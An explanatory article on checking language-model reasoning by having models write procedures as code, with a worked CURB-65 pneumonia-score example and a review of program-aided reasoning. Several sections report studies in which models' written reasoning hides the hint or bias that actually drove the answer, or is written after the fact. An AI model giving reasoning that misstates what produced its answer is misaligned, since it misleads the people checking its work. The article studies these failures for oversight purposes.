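# Making language model reasoning inspectable by having it execute procedures as code

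## Written reasoning, running code and the model's internal computation

Large language models can carry out written procedures, such as a clinical scoring rule, a benefit eligibility test or a tax computation. Usually the model works through the procedure in sentences and then states a result. It can also write the procedure as a program with named inputs, explicit branches and named intermediate values, such as a laboratory result converted to other units. Either ordinary software or the model itself then works through the program. Code is useful here because a reader can check it line by line against the written rule. But a line of code, the value it returned for a particular patient and the neural network's computation at the time are different things, and evidence about one can be weak evidence about the others.

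### How a language model produces text and reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the neural network computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A sampling procedure picks a token and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. The model writes everything this way, including arithmetic, Python and remarks about its own thinking.

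In each pass, the network turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. The model's internal computation is what happens in these activations while it produces text. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) writes this computation as a set of states $h_{\ell,t}$, which change with the layer $\ell$ and with how far the text has progressed, $t$. The activations do not appear in the output.

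Chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out in words before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained it by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. One of their test questions asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they also showed the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the gain on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, at 16% to 47%, and says the technique has been standard since then.

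Wei and colleagues also ran two controls, one in which the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning and one in which it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as no reasoning at all, so the steps seem to help because of their content and because they come before the answer. The researchers described a chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question. A good deal of later work examines how much this caveat matters.

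The way a language model generates text gives some reason for caution about its written reasoning. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the model as sampling the steps $r_1, \ldots, r_K$ and the answer $a$ from one joint distribution, $p(r_{1:K}, a \mid x; \theta)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The answer is the last part of the same text as the steps. The steps can influence the answer because the network takes them as input, but nothing requires the answer to follow from them, so a model could write "3 + 6 = 9" and then answer 27.

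### Why readers came to distrust prose reasoning

Faithfulness is the usual term for how accurately a stated account of reasoning represents the process that produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it this way and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the account is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. In that situation, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind.

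Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human approval is no test of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decides. They also argue that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will always diverge from the real process on some inputs, and every method will fail a yes-or-no standard. They propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task. Finally, they warn that someone has to verify any claim that a method is "inherently interpretable". This is easy to forget with a program, because it looks about as transparent as an explanation can be.

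In 2023, an experiment by Turpin and colleagues strengthened doubts about chain of thought. They planted a bias in the prompt, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, or an answer attributed to an authority. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that are difficult for language models, the bias systematically shifted the models' answers. The written reasoning never mentioned the bias, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, and gave some other justification instead.

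Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a later version of the test. The experimenter records the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, picks one of the other options at random, and asks again after adding a sentence at the start saying that a Stanford professor favours that option. Only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's option count. A second model then judges whether the reasoning mentions the hint, and if it does not, the test classes the reasoning as unfaithful. For the three fairly small models in the study's main experiments, the test classed the reasoning as unfaithful in at least 80% of the counted cases, whatever the dataset or type of hint. Larger models that developers have trained to reason at length do better. Young gave hints to twelve of them, and they acknowledged an influential hint between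 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a hint does not by itself make a chain of thought unfaithful. A chain of thought compresses a highly distributed computation into a few sentences, so it may leave out the hint and still be accurate in what it includes. When they sampled many chains per question, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or visual markers. Incompleteness therefore probably explains part of the result. This is of limited help to someone who wants to check a scoring rule, because the rule has no place for a professor's opinion, and an account that omits such an influence will mislead the checker whether or not it counts as faithful.

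Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, left the question alone and tampered with the reasoning. They used a model with 175 billion parameters, eight multiple-choice tasks and four tests:

- Early answering: cut the chain off after some sentence and ask for the answer at once.
- Adding mistakes: replace one sentence with a wrong version and let the model continue from there.
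- Paraphrasing: reword the beginning of the chain, in case the exact phrasing carries hidden information.
- Filler tokens: put dots in place of the chain, in case the extra computation alone is what helps.

Dots brought no gain, and rewording the chain did little harm. In the early-answering test, the chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. In one example from the mistakes test, the model's answer depends on the chain. The question asks for 24% of 30%, and the original chain arrives at 7.2%, which the model picks. When "24%" in the chain is changed to "20%", the continuation arrives at 6%, which is not among the options, and the model picks 4.67%.

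On the easiest set of science questions, the model was right 96% of the time with or without the chain, so it could answer without the written steps. That makes the reasoning post hoc, in the sense that the conclusion was already fixed. Lanham and colleagues note that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, though there is less reason to think it is. They also report that larger models tend to change their answers less when they reason, and interpret this as a decline in faithfulness with size. This finding is less certain. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the measurement on three other families of models and corrected it for weak models' common tendency to favour a particular option letter. The corrected measure tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74), so it may mostly measure whether a model can already do the task.

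Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, studied single reasoning steps by having a model continue many times from each point in a chain and recording how often it reached its original final answer. In one geometry solution, the model wrote twice, in nearly the same words, that it might have made an error. The probability of the final answer did not change after the first remark, but it rose from about 52% to about 94% after the second, because the model had found a sign error in a coordinate. Someone reading only the text would have had little reason to treat the two remarks differently.

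### What an interpreter does

An interpreter, such as Python's, is ordinary software that runs code by fixed rules. It executes statements in the order the program sets and updates the program state, meaning the variables' current values and the point execution has reached. *Debugging code world models* (2026) gives the example of a program that calls a function that adds one to its argument. When the argument is 3, the state inside the function goes from x = 3 to x = 3, y = 4, and the function returns 4.

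An execution trace is the record an interpreter produces of the steps it ran and the values they returned. Whoever sets up the trace decides how much detail it includes. The traces used in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) show the current line of code, and variables only where their values change. For *CodeAlchemy* (2026), a project that builds training data, a model inserted 15 to 25 reporting points in each program that output a line whenever the program entered a function, took a branch, ran a loop iteration or changed a value of interest.

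Interpreters are deterministic, while sampling from a language model generally is not. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) expresses this by giving probability one to a single output, Exec(x, z), for a program z and a problem x. Programs that draw random numbers or read the clock can produce different outputs on different runs, and *CodeAlchemy* ran every file three times to weed out such cases. A scoring rule does neither, so its program returns the same score from the same inputs every time, and the interpreter does not skip lines even when the answer is obvious.

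### The program, the run and the internal computation

Suppose that a protocol counts a patient as having a fever at 38.0 °C or above, and that the chart gives temperatures in Fahrenheit. A model writes two lines:

```
temp_c = (temp_f - 32) * 5 / 9
fever = temp_c >= 38.0
```

The program specifies what was to be done. A reader can see from these lines that the conversion is right and that a patient at exactly 38.0 counts as feverish, as the protocol requires, without trusting the model or knowing anything about any patient.

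The run consists of the steps that Python executed and the values it used. Its trace might show temp_f = 101.3, temp_c = 38.5 and fever = True, which tells the reader that those two lines produced the result "fever" from the number 101.3. The trace doesn't show whether 101.3 was the right number. For example, the chart may list 101.3 at admission and 99.1 an hour ago, when the protocol requires the latest reading. The code would then run correctly but give the wrong answer, because the mistake happened in the extraction step, where the model reads a text to fill in the values that the procedure needs.

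The internal computation is how the network came to write >= instead of > and to pass on 101.3. It may have compared the times of the two readings and mixed up their order. It may have taken the first number that looked like a temperature, or the word "sepsis" elsewhere in the chart may have made it more likely to choose the higher reading. The program and the trace are the same in all these cases, so telling them apart requires changing the chart and seeing what the model does, or looking at the activations.

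In program-aided reasoning, the model writes a program for a question and an interpreter runs it to get the answer. This settles part of the worry about faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues observe of one such method that the program cannot be an afterthought, because running it produces the answer. They add that post-hoc reasoning may still be a problem. For example, a model that had already arrived at "fever" could write a program whose only line is `fever = True`, and the interpreter would run it.

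### Execution traces and simulated traces

A model can also write a trace itself, without an interpreter running the code. If asked what the two lines above do with 101.3, it can generate "temp_c = 38.5, fever = True" token by token in the interpreter's format. This is a simulated trace, and its text may be identical to that of a trace from an interpreter.

The literature does not consistently distinguish running code from a model's prediction of what the code would do. One prompt in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) tells the model that it is an interpreter and must execute a program, then asks it to "predict the execution trace". *CWM* (2025), which presents a model trained on records of real Python runs, calls what the model writes "execution trace prediction", which at least makes clear that the output is a prediction. Tong and colleagues count a language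 model's pass over code as a form of execution, and they use "trace" to mean the written reasoning or the program, before anything has run.

*Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) uses both kinds of trace in a single exchange with the model. For each task, Cohen and Cohen wrote a small Python program that works only on a handful of example questions. In one program, the function sport_for finds the sport that a phrase belongs to by looking it up in a short list. They ran each program and put the printed traces in the prompt. The model then wrote a trace in the same format for a new question, without seeing the code or using an interpreter. In this new trace, the value that sport_for returns is the model's own judgement rather than the result of a lookup, though it is still written as a function call.

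Having the model simulate the code allows for steps that ordinary code can't perform. No ordinary Python function can tell which sport an arbitrary phrase belongs to, and many written rules contain steps of that sort ("the patient appears confused"). But while an execution trace shows that the steps took place with the recorded values, a simulated trace is only chain of thought in a stricter notation. The doubts of 2023 therefore apply to it in full. The model may have reached the answer without the intermediate lines, or under an influence that doesn't appear in them. Accuracy can suffer as well. When Tong and colleagues had six models work through programs that the models had written themselves, 17.37% of the answers were correct, compared with 48.84% when Python ran the same programs. If a program is complete, anyone can run it and compare the two traces line by line, but a step like sport_for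 can't be checked this way because it has no code to run.

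## Turning a written rule into code: a worked example

CURB-65 is a score that doctors use to judge how severe an adult's pneumonia is. The name abbreviates its five criteria: confusion, urea, respiratory rate, blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A patient gets one point for each criterion they meet. Four of the criteria are numerical comparisons, so an interpreter can evaluate them. Confusion requires a judgement about the wording of the note, like the sport_for step in Cohen and Cohen's program.

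### The written rule

The 2025 pneumonia guideline from NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the health service in England, gives one point for each of the following in hospital patients:

- Confusion: 8 or less on the Abbreviated Mental Test (ten short questions), or new disorientation in person, place or time.
- Urea: over 7 mmol/L.
- Respiratory rate: 30 breaths per minute or more.
- Blood pressure: systolic below 90 mmHg, or diastolic 60 mmHg or below.
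- Age: 65 or more.

A total of 0 or 1 means a low risk of death (under 3%), 2 an intermediate risk (3% to 15%), and 3 to 5 a high risk (over 15%). At 2, NICE suggests considering a hospital bed or one of several alternatives, such as hospital care at home, while at 3 it suggests inpatient care, with referral to critical care if appropriate. The first-choice antibiotic also changes, from amoxicillin for moderate disease to co-amoxiclav with clarithromycin for severe disease. NICE wants doctors to use the score together with clinical judgement, so a program for CURB-65 covers only part of the decision.

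Not every publication words the rule the same way. *Correlation of Pneumonia Severity Index and CURB-65 Score with Neutrophil/Lymphocyte Ratio* gives one point each for a respiratory rate above 30, a diastolic pressure below 60 and an age above 65. A patient who is exactly 65, with a rate of 30 and a diastolic pressure of 60, gets three points under NICE's wording and none under this one. Such differences are easy to miss in prose, but whoever writes the code has to choose, for example, between `>=` and `>`. A language model's training data probably includes both versions, which is a good reason to give the model the exact rule rather than rely on its recall.

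### The program and its trace

An invented patient, aged 71, has a respiratory rate of 28, a blood pressure of 118/58 and a blood urea nitrogen of 15 mg/dL. The patient's note also includes the line "muddled last night, oriented now".

Urea is usually reported in America as blood urea nitrogen, or BUN. BUN measures the mass of nitrogen in the urea, while the rule uses the amount of urea in millimoles. One millimole of urea contains 28 mg of nitrogen and a litre is ten decilitres, so multiplying BUN in mg/dL by 10/28, or about 0.357, gives urea in mmol/L. The program below has a named step for the conversion and for each criterion. Python's `int` turns True into 1 and False into 0.

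```
def curb65(age, resp_rate, systolic, diastolic, bun_mg_dl, confusion):
    urea_mmol_l     = bun_mg_dl * 0.357
    confusion_point = int(confusion)
    urea_point      = int(urea_mmol_l > 7)
    resp_point      = int(resp_rate >= 30)
    pressure_point  = int(systolic < 90 or diastolic <= 60)
    age_point       = int(age >= 65)
    score = (confusion_point + urea_point + resp_point
             + pressure_point + age_point)
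    if score <= 1:
        band = "low"
    elif score == 2:
        band = "intermediate"
    else:
        band = "high"
    return score, band
```

For this patient, with confusion set to False, the trace contains these values (to three decimal places):

```
age = 71              resp_rate = 28
systolic = 118        diastolic = 58
bun_mg_dl = 15        confusion = False

urea_mmol_l     = 5.355
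confusion_point = 0
urea_point      = 0      (5.355 > 7 is False)
resp_point      = 0      (28 >= 30 is False)
pressure_point  = 1      (58 <= 60 is True)
age_point       = 1      (71 >= 65 is True)
score           = 2
band            = "intermediate"
```

The urea comes to about 5.36 mmol/L and gives no point. The two points come from the diastolic pressure and the age. Someone with NICE's list can check every line in about a minute. They can also see that the respiratory rate is only two breaths per minute below its threshold, so a slightly higher rate would have put the patient in the high band.

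A programmer could write all this as one long sum and get the same score, but the trace would contain only the inputs and the number 2, and the reader would have to redo the calculation to learn which criteria the patient met. Naming the steps helps even when no interpreter runs them. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its reasoning on medical scores as a series of Python-like steps, each with a name, inputs and an output. The names come from a small fixed vocabulary: extract the patient data, convert the units, evaluate the rule, add to the score. Each criterion should have its own evaluation step, so a reader or a short automatic check can detect a skipped criterion by counting those steps.

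### Leaving out the conversion

Now suppose that the program has no conversion step and the urea line reads:

```
urea_point = int(bun_mg_dl > 7)
```

Python compares 15 with 7 and returns 1. The score becomes 3 and the band becomes "high", which puts the patient in the group for which NICE suggests inpatient care and stronger antibiotics. The last two lines of the trace look normal because 3 is an ordinary score. The reader can see the error in the urea line, which compares a value in mg/dL with a threshold in mmol/L.

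They see it only because the variable's name includes its unit. If the programmer had called it `urea`, the trace would show urea = 15 and a point for exceeding 7, identical to a correct trace for a patient whose urea is 15 mmol/L. A check for implausible values wouldn't catch the mistake, since 15 is plausible in both units. The guideline's wording makes the slip more likely, because NICE calls the criterion "raised blood urea nitrogen" but gives the threshold in mmol/L. A model that reads this alongside an American laboratory report finds the same name in both.

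The missing conversion changes the urea point only when the BUN is above 7 mg/dL and no higher than about 19.6 mg/dL (7 divided by 0.357). Most healthy adults fall in that range. At 25 mg/dL, both versions give the point, so testing the program only on patients with failing kidneys would not reveal the error. Leng and colleagues describe a similar case, a trace that uses the wrong measurement for one rule, skips a second and never checks the units for a third, but still reaches the right answer. Training that rewards only right answers would reinforce such a trace.

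Another option is to leave the BUN as it is and convert the threshold. Published versions of the converted threshold differ. *Real-World Experience of Ceftobiprole for Community- and Hospital-Acquired Pneumonia* uses more than 19 mg/dL, and the paper with the shifted boundaries uses more than 20. For whole-number results, the first limit agrees with the conversion, but under the second, a patient with a BUN of exactly 20, or 7.14 mmol/L, loses a point. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), which programs CURB-65 and five other emergency-medicine calculators, lists this threshold among the ambiguous parts of the original sources and documents the reading chosen. Readers can see in the code which limit a program uses, though the code can't establish which one is right.

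In Vera Zúñiga's system, the language model copies the number and unit from the note, and code does any unit conversion. This is safer than asking the model for the urea in mmol/L, because the model could then convert the value wrongly, or fail to convert it, before the trace begins.

### What the extraction step decided

The trace begins with `confusion = False`. The note reads "muddled last night, oriented now", and someone or something converted those words to `False` before the program started.

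The guideline allows both readings. If the criterion refers to the patient's state at the assessment, False is right. If a new episode of disorientation since the illness began is enough, last night may count, which would make the score 3. It is also unclear whether "muddled" means disoriented in person, place or time, or just slow and sleepy. The answer also depends on how confusion is defined. *Utility of quick sepsis-related organ failure assessment (qSOFA) to predict outcome* defines the criterion as a score of 14 or less on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a 15-point scale of responsiveness on which confused speech lowers the score by one point. "Muddled" probably meets that definition, but it is still unclear whether last night counts.

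So a judgement about five words decides between the intermediate and the high band, and the program contains no trace of it. Reading the code more carefully won't help. What does help is to store the source of each value next to the value. Vera Zúñiga's extractor returns a status, a value, a unit, a confidence and an exact quotation for every input. For this patient, part of the record might look like this:

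```
bun        present   15 mg/dL   "BUN 15 mg/dL"
confusion  absent    -          "muddled last night, oriented now"
```

Code then searches the note for each quotation. If the exact words aren't there, it discards the value and marks the input as unknown. This catches values that the model made up. It doesn't catch misreadings, where the quotation is real but doesn't support the value beside it. A person can check for those by comparing the two, without searching the whole chart. For example, the quotation "BUN 31 in March" would show that the model had taken a result from an earlier visit.

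Vera Zúñiga asks for the shortest exact quotation that supports the value. For "absent", that could be just "oriented now", which would leave out the half of the sentence that raises the doubt. For a criterion like confusion, it seems better to ask for every passage that bears on it, including those that count against the value.

Part of the judgement can also move into the program. The model could extract two facts, whether the patient was disoriented last night and whether they are disoriented now, and a line of code could then state which of them counts:

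```
confusion = disoriented_now
```

A doctor who disagrees with this policy can find it and change it for all patients at once. The model still has to decide whether "muddled" means disoriented, so some judgement always stays in the extraction step. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) divide the work the same way for lung cancer. The model extracts the raw evidence about the tumour, and code works out the cancer's stage from it.

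### Unknown values

If the note said nothing about the patient's mental state, the correct value for confusion would be "unknown", which Python represents as None. The program above would then stop with an error at `int(None)`. But a programmer could easily have written the line as `1 if confusion else 0`, which treats None like False and awards no point. The trace would show confusion_point = 0, just as it does for a patient whom a doctor had examined and found to be fully oriented.

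Many systems deliberately assume that a finding the note doesn't mention is absent or normal. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the standard test of medical calculation for language models, does this too, according to Vera Zúñiga. In Vera Zúñiga's own tests on synthetic patients, the assumption put 8.5% of them in too low a risk category.

The alternative is to compute a range. Each criterion is worth one point at most, so if the known criteria give k points and u criteria are unknown, the score lies between k and k + u. The invented patient has two points without confusion:

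```
known_points     = 2
unknown_criteria = 1      (confusion)
score_range      = 2 to 3
possible_bands   = "intermediate", "high"
```

The program can't assign a risk band here, and the trace shows which fact is missing. Someone should ask the patient what day it is. For a patient with no points from the other four criteria, the score would be 0 or 1, both low risk, so nobody would need to ask.

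When several inputs are unknown, one is worth asking about if it could change the band for some combination of the others. Suppose confusion and urea are both unknown and the patient has no other points, so the score could range from 0 to 2. Neither finding alone would move the patient out of the low band, but both together would, so both are worth asking about. If the patient is not confused, the range shrinks to 0 to 1 and urea no longer matters. This is why Vera Zúñiga's program recomputes the range after every answer.

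Blood pressure needs more care because one criterion depends on two readings. A diastolic pressure of 58 earns the point even if the systolic reading is missing, but a systolic pressure of 118 isn't enough to decide the criterion without the diastolic reading. The program therefore has to check whether the available data decide each criterion, not just count the blanks in the form.

Missing values are common. Of 85 published case reports that Vera Zúñiga checked, only 49.4% contained enough information to determine the CURB-65 band. *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model* (Morales, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a Brazilian hospital's assistant in which GPT-4 works out CURB-65 from instructions in its prompt, without a program. Its instructions are to give guidance related to the score once it has at least two of the five data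 points. If only the invented patient's age of 71 and respiratory rate of 28 were known, the score could be anywhere from 1 to 4, which covers all three bands.

### Who writes the code, who supplies the values and who executes

Khandekar and colleagues sorted language models' mistakes on medical calculations into wrong rules, wrong values from the patient's note and wrong arithmetic. A system designer can choose separately who or what writes the rule as code, supplies the values and executes the steps. The systems in this section and ordinary program-aided reasoning differ mainly in these three choices.

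| System | Who writes the code | Who supplies the values | Who executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program-aided reasoning | The model, for each question | The model | An interpreter |
| Vera Zúñiga | A physician with AI assistance, once | The model; a clinician fills gaps | An interpreter |
| Lu and colleagues | Models draft it and the researchers check it, once | The model | An interpreter |
| Leng and colleagues | Nobody; the prompt states the rule in words | The model | The model |
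| Morales and colleagues | Nobody; the prompt states the rule in words | The model, from the doctor's question | The model |

A model that writes a new program for each question needs no preparation and can handle a rule that nobody has coded before, but each program needs its own review. The model may include the urea conversion for one patient and omit it for the next, so a reviewer who has approved one program knows little about the others.

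Experts who write the code once can put much more effort into looking up the original publications, recording how they read the ambiguous parts and testing the result. Vera Zúñiga used property-based tests, in which software generates many inputs and checks that a statement holds for all of them, for example that every way of filling in the unknowns gives a score inside the computed range. The finished code is a rule executor, which is fixed code that applies a rule to extracted values without calling the model. The 2026 review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* cites an evaluation by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built calculators reduced wrong answers more than a code interpreter alone did. But somebody has to write a rule executor for every rule and revise it when the guideline changes.

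Models can do much of that work without writing a new program for every patient. Lu and colleagues had two current models draft the code for their guidelines, then tested it, reviewed it by hand and froze it before the evaluation. *AgentMD* describes a larger version of the same idea, in which a model wrote 2,164 clinical calculators from the medical literature. Over 85% were accurate in quality checks. That leaves perhaps several hundred with faults, and a fault in a reusable calculator affects every patient it is used on. For a rule as short and widely used as CURB-65, there seems to be little reason to write a new program each time.

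Letting a model supply the values is useful because much of the information exists only in free text. Khandekar and colleagues' patient notes average over 500 words and may mention the same quantity several times or under different names. Copying the values out by hand takes time that doctors don't have. But if a hospital's laboratory system already stores the BUN as a number with a unit, there is little reason to have a model read it from a paragraph. A doctor at the bedside can also test for confusion directly, and a model's reading of "muddled last night" can't replace that test. A rule executor's decisions depend on where its values come from. When Lu and colleagues kept their executor unchanged but gave it a free-text patient profile and a cancer stage predicted by the model, its decisions matched the clinicians' plans far less often.

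Choosing an executor means trading an interpreter's repeatability against a model's ability to carry out steps that have no code. For CURB-65, that ability is useful only for deciding whether the patient is confused, because the remaining steps are comparisons and addition. An interpreter could execute much less of a rule that calls for judgement at every line.

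## Having an interpreter run the model's code

In the CURB-65 example, an interpreter can do almost everything that comes after reading the note. Program-aided reasoning extends this division of work to questions nobody has written code for in advance. Three research groups published versions of the method within a few months of each other, around the start of 2023.

### From the question to the answer

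*PAL* (Gao, Madaan et al., 2022) describes a method called program-aided language models. Its prompt contains a few example questions, each followed by a short Python program instead of the worded reasoning and answer used in chain-of-thought prompts. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores these three numbers under descriptive names, multiplies the number of bagels by their price to get `money_spent`, and subtracts that from the initial amount to get `money_left`. It then copies the result into a variable called `answer`, but the solution in the prompt doesn't include the value, 8.

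The new question goes at the end of the prompt, and the model continues in the same pattern. Given Wei and colleagues' question about the cafeteria's apples, it might write:

```
apples_initial = 23
apples_used = 20
apples_bought = 6
apples_left = apples_initial - apples_used
answer = apples_left + apples_bought
```

Once the model has written the program, the surrounding software passes it to Python, which runs it from top to bottom. The software then reads the value of `answer`. A trace would show apples_left = 3 and answer = 9. A model that reasons in words can write "3 + 6 = 9" and still answer 27, but here the software takes the final answer directly from the variable, so the model doesn't have to write it.

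The first three lines are the extraction step. The model extracts the values and writes the procedure together, so the values become constants in the program. Extraction sometimes involves judgement. In another of Gao and colleagues' worked examples, the question lists items such as potatoes, onions, tables and fridges, and asks how many vegetables there are. The model decides which items are vegetables and writes a table of them with their quantities, which Python adds up. The model also notes in a comment that it is leaving out the furniture and the fridges, but Python ignores comments.

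### What the run guarantees

Let $x$ be the question, $\theta$ the network's weights, $z$ the program and $v$ its input values, including any constants that the model typed into it. The model samples $z$ and $v$ from a distribution $p(z, v \mid x; \theta)$. The interpreter then determines the answer $a$:

$$p(a \mid z, v, x; \theta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \mathrm{Exec}(z, v) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

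Neither $x$ nor $\theta$ appears on the right-hand side, so given the program and its inputs, the answer depends on neither the question nor the model. Another model or a person who wrote the same program with the same values would get the same answer. With chain of thought, the distribution of the answer given the written steps still depends on both the question and the weights.

This holds only if the program is deterministic, it does not call the model while it runs, and nothing alters the answer afterwards. The last condition is easy to overlook. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested a very similar method on multiple-choice algebra questions. For one question, the program calculates that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, but the options are times of day. The model therefore gets the number back and works out in words which option fits, by converting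 2.05 hours to 2 hours and 3 minutes and adding that to 11 am. Running the code does not guarantee that this step is correct.

The guarantee also lets a reader predict what the program would return for other inputs. If the invented CURB-65 patient had a respiratory rate of 30 instead of 28, the same program would return a score of 3. The whole system might still return a different score. If the model writes a new program for every patient, it may write a different one for a chart with a rate of 30. Even with a rule executor, the model could extract the other values differently.

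The equation does not restrict $p(z, v \mid x; \theta)$, so it holds for every program that runs, including wrong and absurd ones. Gao and colleagues made a harder version of GSM8K by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. In one altered question, a bumper-car rink has 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and the task is to find how many are yellow. With the new number, the correct program for the original question runs in Python without an error and returns −46,593,607.

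A program can also misrepresent the question by leaving out information. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, followed by the fact that Harry read *Walden*. A logic solver, software that derives conclusions from formal statements, cannot determine whether Harry gains knowledge because the translation never stated that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists such omissions among the main weaknesses of solver-based methods, along with small translation errors that have large effects on the result.

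Running the program also does not show why the model wrote it, because quite different internal computations can produce the same $z$ and $v$, as in the fever example.

### What PAL and Program of Thoughts found

Both groups mainly used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. On GSM8K, it solved 19.7% of the questions when it answered directly, 65.6% with chain of thought and 72.0% with PAL. On the version with large numbers, chain of thought fell to 23.1% and PAL only to 61.2%. Gao and colleagues compared 25 cases by hand. In 16 of them, the model's written reasoning was nearly the same for small and large numbers, so the arithmetic was usually at fault. For example, the model correctly took 5% off $140, but when the price was $3,921,772.07, it set up the same calculation and got a result about $5,000 too high.

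The comparison on large numbers somewhat favors PAL. Recalculating over a thousand answers by hand would have taken too long, so Gao and colleagues mostly took programs that PAL wrote for the original questions, put in the new numbers and used the output as the reference answer. A program that reached the original answer by luck would then produce a wrong reference, which PAL might well match. They checked 25 of the programs and found them all correct, and the gap of 38 points is much too large for a few wrong references to explain.

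Chen and colleagues got almost the same result on GSM8K (71.6%), and larger gains on questions about companies' financial reports, where the numbers often run into the millions. On one such dataset, FinQA, accuracy rose from 40.4% with chain of thought to 64.5% with programs. GPT-4 also did better with programs, solving 74.0% of FinQA compared with 58.2% with chain of thought. Correcting the arithmetic in a chain of thought with a calculator helped much less, raising Codex's score on GSM8K by about two points.

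*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) separates planning (extracting the variables and stating how they are related) from execution (working the plan through to an answer). Gao and colleagues ran ablations that test both, removing or changing one part of the method at a time. The results below are for Codex on GSM8K.

| What the model wrote | What computed the answer | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | The model | 19.7% |
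| A program, then the answer | The model | 23.2% |
| A program reduced to one expression | Python | 47.8% |
| A program with single-letter variable names | Python | 59.0% |
| Reasoning in words, then the answer | The model | 65.6% |
| Single-letter names, with comments | Python | 69.0% |
| The full PAL program | Python | 72.0% |

When Codex had to work out the program's result itself instead of using the interpreter, the solve rate dropped from 72.0% to 23.2%, only 3.5 points above answering directly. A good program therefore helped very little without an interpreter to run it. Gao and colleagues conclude that language models can specify a plan but can't execute it. That conclusion goes a bit further than the test supports, because the model had to write the final number immediately after the program, without writing out the intermediate values, which is harder than writing a simulated trace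 line by line.

The 13-point drop with single-letter names has a different cause. Python treats `a` and `money_initial` alike, so the model must be writing worse programs. Chen and colleagues found a similar drop on GSM8K, from 71.6% to 60.2%, but a drop of only 1.4 points on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems with fewer quantities to keep apart. Descriptive names therefore help the model as well as the reader. But the interpreter doesn't check that a name matches its value, so it will run `urea_mmol_l = 15` without an error even if the value is in mg/dL.

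Chen and colleagues also looked at what went wrong in 198 of their program-aided answers on TAT-QA, a dataset of questions about tables and text in financial reports. In 47% of them, the model had assigned wrong values to the variables. The logic was wrong in 33%, and both were wrong in 15%. In the remaining 5%, the researchers thought the answer was actually correct. About three in five failures therefore involved wrong values, and running the program more carefully would not have prevented any of these.

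When they gave the model only an instruction and no worked programs, it sometimes did its reasoning in comments and left little for the code to compute. They made the `#` character, which starts a comment in Python, slightly less likely during sampling, and accuracy improved considerably. Program-aided reasoning also requires a model that can program competently. With text-davinci-001, an early and fairly weak model, Gao and colleagues measured 26.5% accuracy for chain of thought and 8.6% for PAL.

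### The claim of faithfulness by construction

The groups behind PAL and Program of Thoughts were mostly interested in accuracy. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, were interested in whether the written reasoning explains the answer. They begin with a chain of thought about a boy who sells lego sets to buy video games. The chain adds up his money, arrives at $200, and then gives 0 as the number of lego sets he has left. The number 0 appears nowhere in the steps. (He has two left.)

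Their method has two stages, called translation and problem solving. In the first, the model breaks the question into numbered subquestions. For each one, the model writes the earlier subquestions it depends on, a quotation or piece of outside knowledge that supports it, and a line of code. In the second stage, a deterministic solver executes the code. One test question asks how many dozen eggs someone eats in four weeks if she makes a three-egg omelette every morning. The ordinary chain of thought stopped at 84 eggs. The translated version had a separate subquestion for the number of eggs in a dozen, with "external knowledge" as its support, and the program returned 7.

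Lyu and colleagues used Python for word problems, Datalog for questions that require combining several facts, and PDDL, a planning language, to plan a household robot's actions. With Codex, the method beat chain of thought on nine of ten datasets. The average gain was 4.4 points on word problems, 1.9 on planning, 4.0 on questions that combine facts, and 18.1 on working out family relationships from a short story.

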